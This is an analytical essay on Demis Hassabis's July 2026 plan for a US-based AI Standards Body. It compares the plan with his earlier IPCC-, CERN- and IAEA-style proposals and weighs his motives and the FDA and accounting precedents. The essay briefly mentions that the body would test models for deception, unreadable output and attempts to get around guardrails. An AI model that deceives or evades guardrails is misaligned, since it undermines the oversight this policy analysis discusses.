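Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking said he had been moving away from running Google DeepMind day to day for at least a year. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) describes him as most interested in solving scientific problems and preventing AI from accidentally causing a catastrophe. Nine days after he gave up the chief executive's job, *From Famagusta roots to AI’s top table* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reported that he was using the change to press for independent oversight of the most powerful models.

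Hassabis's support for Amodei's September call is the clearest sign of his position since then. The call included coordination with China, which his July essay never mentioned. He had wanted something similar for years, so he plausibly supports that step too, but backing a rival's general appeal doesn't show that he accepts every part of it. He does not seem to have made a new proposal since August for an international laboratory or inspectorate, or to have said publicly what should happen if the Standards Body missed his deadline.

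## What the July 2026 plan keeps, drops and adds

Of the three jobs Hassabis wanted international institutions to do, testing is the only one his July 2026 plan develops. He describes it in more detail than anything he had proposed before. Joint research gets only a phrase near the end of the essay, and scientific assessment is reduced to keeping the tests up to date. The Standards Body would also be an organisation for companies, supervised by one government, whereas the IPCC, CERN and the IAEA are organisations of governments.

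### The proposals side by side

Hassabis never said who would set up or fund most of the earlier bodies. Where he gave no details, the table lists the arrangements of the institution he used as a model.

| | Panel like the IPCC | Laboratory like CERN | Body like the IAEA | Standards Body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Assess published research | Safety research; in later versions, building AGI | Audit and certify models | Test frontier models before release |
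| Founding authority | Two UN agencies | A treaty between European states | A treaty open to all states | The US government, with a new law for the mandatory stage |
| Membership | Governments | Governments | Governments | In effect, the frontier labs |
| Funding | Voluntary contributions, mostly from governments | Member states, roughly by national income | Member states | Mostly the labs |
| What it tests or counts | Nothing | Nothing | Nuclear material; in Hassabis's AI version, deception and unreadable output | Cyber, biological and other dangerous capabilities, deception, attempts to get around guardrails |
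| Power to enforce | None | None over outsiders | Can refer a state to the UN Security Council; Hassabis mentioned only a certificate | None at first; later, a model that fails stays off the US market |
| Slowdown | None | A pause if every big company joined, then slower joint work | None mentioned | Could coordinate one among the frontier labs |

The most important change is that the members would be labs instead of governments. Under full IAEA safeguards, a government answers for all the nuclear material on its territory, but a lab that joins the Standards Body would answer only for the models it submits. The advantage is that a handful of companies can agree on a test much faster than a hundred governments can. Countries without a frontier lab would lose the most. Kenya has the same right as the United States to object to a line in an IPCC summary, but it would have no formal say over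 an American body's tests.

The July plan has stronger enforcement than the certificate Hassabis suggested in April, because the Standards Body could eventually keep a model out of the American market. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* points out that this threat of exclusion is the only reason he gives for a foreign company to submit to American approval. Washington can also impose this penalty without asking any other government, which is probably a large part of why he turned to Washington.

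The provision for a slowdown is only partly new. Hassabis had already backed a conditional pause at Davos in January, when he said that a pause by the West alone would be no use. In July he wanted a body that could coordinate a slowdown among labs that might all be American. By his January standard, that would achieve little. He could reply that a short slowdown is worth having if the American labs are far enough ahead to keep their lead. The essay doesn't make this argument, and it became harder to make a week later, when a Chinese company had almost caught up.

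### What became of the three jobs

Hassabis's July essay keeps the tests for deception and unreadable output that he wanted in April, and adds several for dangerous capabilities. American federal agencies and the National Laboratories would do the most sensitive testing, whereas the body he proposed in April would have relied on national AI safety institutes.

He also changed what a developer gets for taking part, from a certificate in April that a model had certain safeguards to the designation "Frontier" in July, which he expects to carry prestige. But a lab earns that designation by scoring well on capability tests, whether or not its model is safe. A hospital choosing between two Frontier-class models would know that both were powerful, but it would also want to know which had passed the safety tests. The essay doesn't say whether the body would publish those results. During the voluntary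 stage, when a lab can release a model that failed, publishing them would be the body's main way of putting pressure on the lab.

The July plan keeps almost nothing of the joint laboratory. At Davos, as quoted in *Hassabis on the future of AI*, he imagined "all the best minds in the world" taking the last steps to AGI together. The July essay closes with an appeal for "bringing the best minds together to work on the challenges we face". The wording is so close that he may well have still had the laboratory in mind, and he had mentioned one in the Stanford talk published a month earlier. But the essay proposes no shared workplace or funding for them. Its main provision for research is that each frontier lab should spend enough on its own safety and security work.

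A lab could do that and keep its best safety methods to itself. The Standards Body could reduce this problem fairly easily by requiring labs to share those methods as a condition of Frontier status. Antitrust law would probably allow this. Some labs would reasonably object that a method for making agents reliable is worth money, but the essay already encourages them to publish technical details of their models.

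Scientific assessment has shrunk in a less obvious way. Hassabis writes that nobody knows for sure what will happen next and that "even the experts disagree". IPCC reports set out disagreements of this kind and rate the strength of the evidence on each side. The Standards Body's staff would instead revise its benchmarks, perhaps every quarter. If every new model scored above 95% on a virology test, the staff would replace it with a harder one. They would still need to know whether a high score means that a novice could use the model to make a dangerous virus, and virologists may disagree about that. Without some answer, the staff can't choose a sensible pass mark. The Council on Foreign Relations article on designing an AI regulator warns that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment" and that test results carry unreported uncertainty.

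This is nevertheless the job Hassabis could most safely leave out, because the UN's scientific panel and the International AI Safety Report already do it. An American body could use their findings when it sets its pass marks. However, the US government voted against appointing the UN panel's members, so the agency overseeing the body might not want it to rely on the panel's work.

The plan also drops civil society. In February 2025 Hassabis told Axios that AI was "too important for it only to be one set of people working on this", and that governments, companies, academics and civil society would all have to take part. He still wanted civil society involved in April 2026, but the board he described in July had no seats for it. The essay calls on "every part of society" to settle the economic and philosophical questions that AGI will raise, but proposes no institution where they could do it.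 The body could lose public support as a result. The Council on Foreign Relations article predicts that the public would not trust a body that tests for what companies and security agencies fear but ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.

### What Hassabis said about cooperation in 2025

In 2025, Hassabis doubted that governments would cooperate on AI. At the Paris summit that February, 58 countries, including China, France and India, signed a statement calling for closer coordination on AI governance. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, and the American vice president, JD Vance, warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. Hassabis told Axios at the summit that rules have "to be international", but said, "There seems to be less cooperation. That doesn't bode well." Axios noted that he had no specific plan for improving it. In April, he told Perrigo that the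 question of international standards and cooperation kept him up at night. He thought then that AGI was perhaps five to ten years away.

He was no more hopeful on June 2, at the South by Southwest festival in London. ABS-CBN's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation 'difficult'* (2025), an AFP story, quotes him as saying that "some form of international cooperation" was the most important thing, since so many countries were doing AI research or hosting data centres. But he said it was "looking quite difficult in today's geopolitical context". He also asked for "smart, adaptable regulation" that could change as the technology did. The July 2026 plan meets that request fairly directly with its quarterly test updates.

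Hassabis did not propose in these remarks that one country go first. When he later did, he chose the United States, one of the two governments that had refused to sign the summit declaration in Paris. American policy had changed by then, at least in practice, because the administration had asked for early access to new models and frozen two of Anthropic's.

### A first step, a retreat or a plan that suits Google

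Hassabis's choice of an American body has at least three possible explanations. He may see it as a first step towards the international institutions he wanted. He may have given up on those institutions because governments wouldn't cooperate. Or he may have designed a body that suits a leading American company, which he was still running when he published the plan. These motives can coexist, but each would lead him to behave differently once the body existed.

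In the essay, Hassabis presents the plan as a first step, a phrase he uses about the United States. He calls the plan "a strong starting point for creating shared international standards" and asks near the end for a "shared global framework". He may have gone further in private. According to 凤凰网's *美媒：DeepMind CEO卸任前推动成立AI安全机构，已与美财长等讨论* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal story, he compared the proposed body to the IAEA when talking to peers. The story relies on unnamed people, and the summary wrongly describes the IAEA as non-governmental, so it is hard to tell what he meant. He might have meant an international inspectorate, or merely a checker that the labs didn't control.

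His conduct since July also fits this explanation reasonably well. In September he said that the details of Amodei's call for a slower pace, which included coordination with China, needed work but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). On December 1 he reposted a statement on AI by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, and called AI oversight and governance very important, according to 新浪网's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026). The article also reports that he looks forward to working with other governments, but Burnham's statement contains nearly the same words, and the reporter may have mixed the two up.

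The essay presents an American body as a first step toward an international one but doesn't propose a second step. Hassabis doesn't suggest offering allies some seats or accepting test results from the British government's institute, though someone who meant to make the body international would have good reason to do either. It would be hard to keep calling the body a first step if he opposed such changes after it opened, or if it ran for several years and he never asked for them.

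The dates don't fit very well with the idea that he had given up on international agreement, though it would explain why he never mentions China and why the plan depends on American law and American customers, which require no treaty. After all three of his gloomy remarks in 2025, he still asked for a laboratory like CERN in January 2026 and a body like the IAEA in April. By July he had spent months briefing the Trump administration, so he was probably promoting an American body in private at about the time he was wishing for an international one in public. The April interviewer had asked what he would do with a magic wand, while the officials could only be interested in what they might actually set up.

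His support for Amodei's call is also slight evidence against a retreat, but practical work on an agreement would be much stronger evidence. One opportunity came in October, when the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States would propose a system with China for warning each other of AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). Trump, however, dismissed the idea of working with China on AI safety the same month. The case for a retreat would be very weak if Hassabis helped to design such a system, and quite strong if he passed up several opportunities of this kind.

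Google's interests explain other parts of the plan, such as the labs' role in writing the first tests. A settled procedure would also protect the labs from the kind of sudden freeze that hit Anthropic. Google also had its own reason to favor a coordinated slowdown. Axios reported in August that Google was struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic, and a company that is behind loses less in a slowdown and might use the time to catch up.

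On September 13, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In his view, everyone accepts that AI needs guardrails, and the dispute is over who writes them and whose interests they protect. Two days later, OpenAI announced that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez competes with these companies, so he isn't neutral, but the announcement made his question more pressing. In the July essay, the United States would establish the body. If three of the labs it is supposed to test set it up instead, they would presumably choose its first board and write its first rules.

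Self-interest explains less well why Hassabis wanted a regulator at all. A company that only wanted to avoid rules had a sympathetic president in Trump, who was dismissing warnings about AI as "hoaxes", and could have joined Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in calling them irresponsible. Hassabis instead proposed tests that would cover Google's own models and might one day keep them off the market. He told Axios that a majority of the board overseeing the tests would be independent. He had also been asking for some kind of AI body since 2023, when Google was in a different competitive position.

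Google's lobbying would be the best evidence on the charge of self-interest. The charge would look weak if Google supported a law making the tests binding, and kept supporting it while one of its own models was failing them. If Google instead worked to prolong the voluntary stage or weaken the independent majority, Gomez would have been largely right, whatever Hassabis intended.

For now, the July 2026 plan seems most likely to be a first step toward international institutions. Hassabis appears to have kept the international goal but stopped treating international agreement as a precondition. Whether this approach is likely to work depends partly on how often national bodies have spread internationally.

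### Two national bodies that tried to set the world's standards

Drug regulation is an encouraging precedent. In 1938 Congress required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before they sold it, and in 1962 it required them to show that the drug worked. As Kahn notes, many countries' regulators now rely heavily on the FDA's decisions. In 1990 regulators and drug companies from the United States, Europe and Japan set up a formal arrangement to agree on common requirements for testing medicines. The companies wanted this because they had been repeating expensive studies for each market. The group is now the International Council for Harmonisation, and China's drug regulator joined it in 2017.

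AI labs could have the same motive, since a lab that sells its models in America, Britain and the EU would rather pass one set of tests than three. But the FDA had two advantages that the Standards Body would lack at the start. The FDA had already had the power to keep drugs off the American market for half a century when the common requirements were introduced. And the members of the 1990 group agreed on how to test drugs but still decided individually which ones to approve, so no government had to accept an American decision.

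Accounting went the other way, and in some respects it is the closer match. Since 1973 a private American organisation, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, has written the rules that American companies follow in their public accounts. The SEC, which also oversees FINRA, recognises those rules and supervises the board. Foreign companies that wanted to sell shares in the United States had to follow the American rules or show how their figures would differ under them. Hassabis also wants to use access to the American market as leverage, and in accounting that market was the world's largest stock market.

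Most countries adopted a rival to the American accounting rules, the International Financial Reporting Standards, which are written by a London-based board with members from many countries. The EU made them compulsory for its listed companies from 2005, and more than 140 jurisdictions now require them. In 2007 the SEC let foreign companies that used them stop reconciling their figures with the American rules. American companies still use the American rules. So the world got a more or less common standard, but it came from the body in which other countries had a say.

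AI has a potential rival body too, since China had already called for a global organisation open to all countries rather than one led by the United States, as ITPro observed when Hassabis published his plan. American allies probably won't prefer a body that China sponsors, but they might well prefer one of their own, since several already have institutes that can test models. Hassabis could make that less likely by having his proposed body copy the drug regulators, sharing test methods with those institutes while leaving release decisions to each government.

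Two cases are too few to show how often this works, but the successful one was slow. The drug regulators' group began 52 years after the FDA got its power over new drugs, and China's regulator took another 27 years to join. Even if AI regulators moved ten times as fast, they would need about eight years to get as far, and Hassabis expects AGI in about four years.
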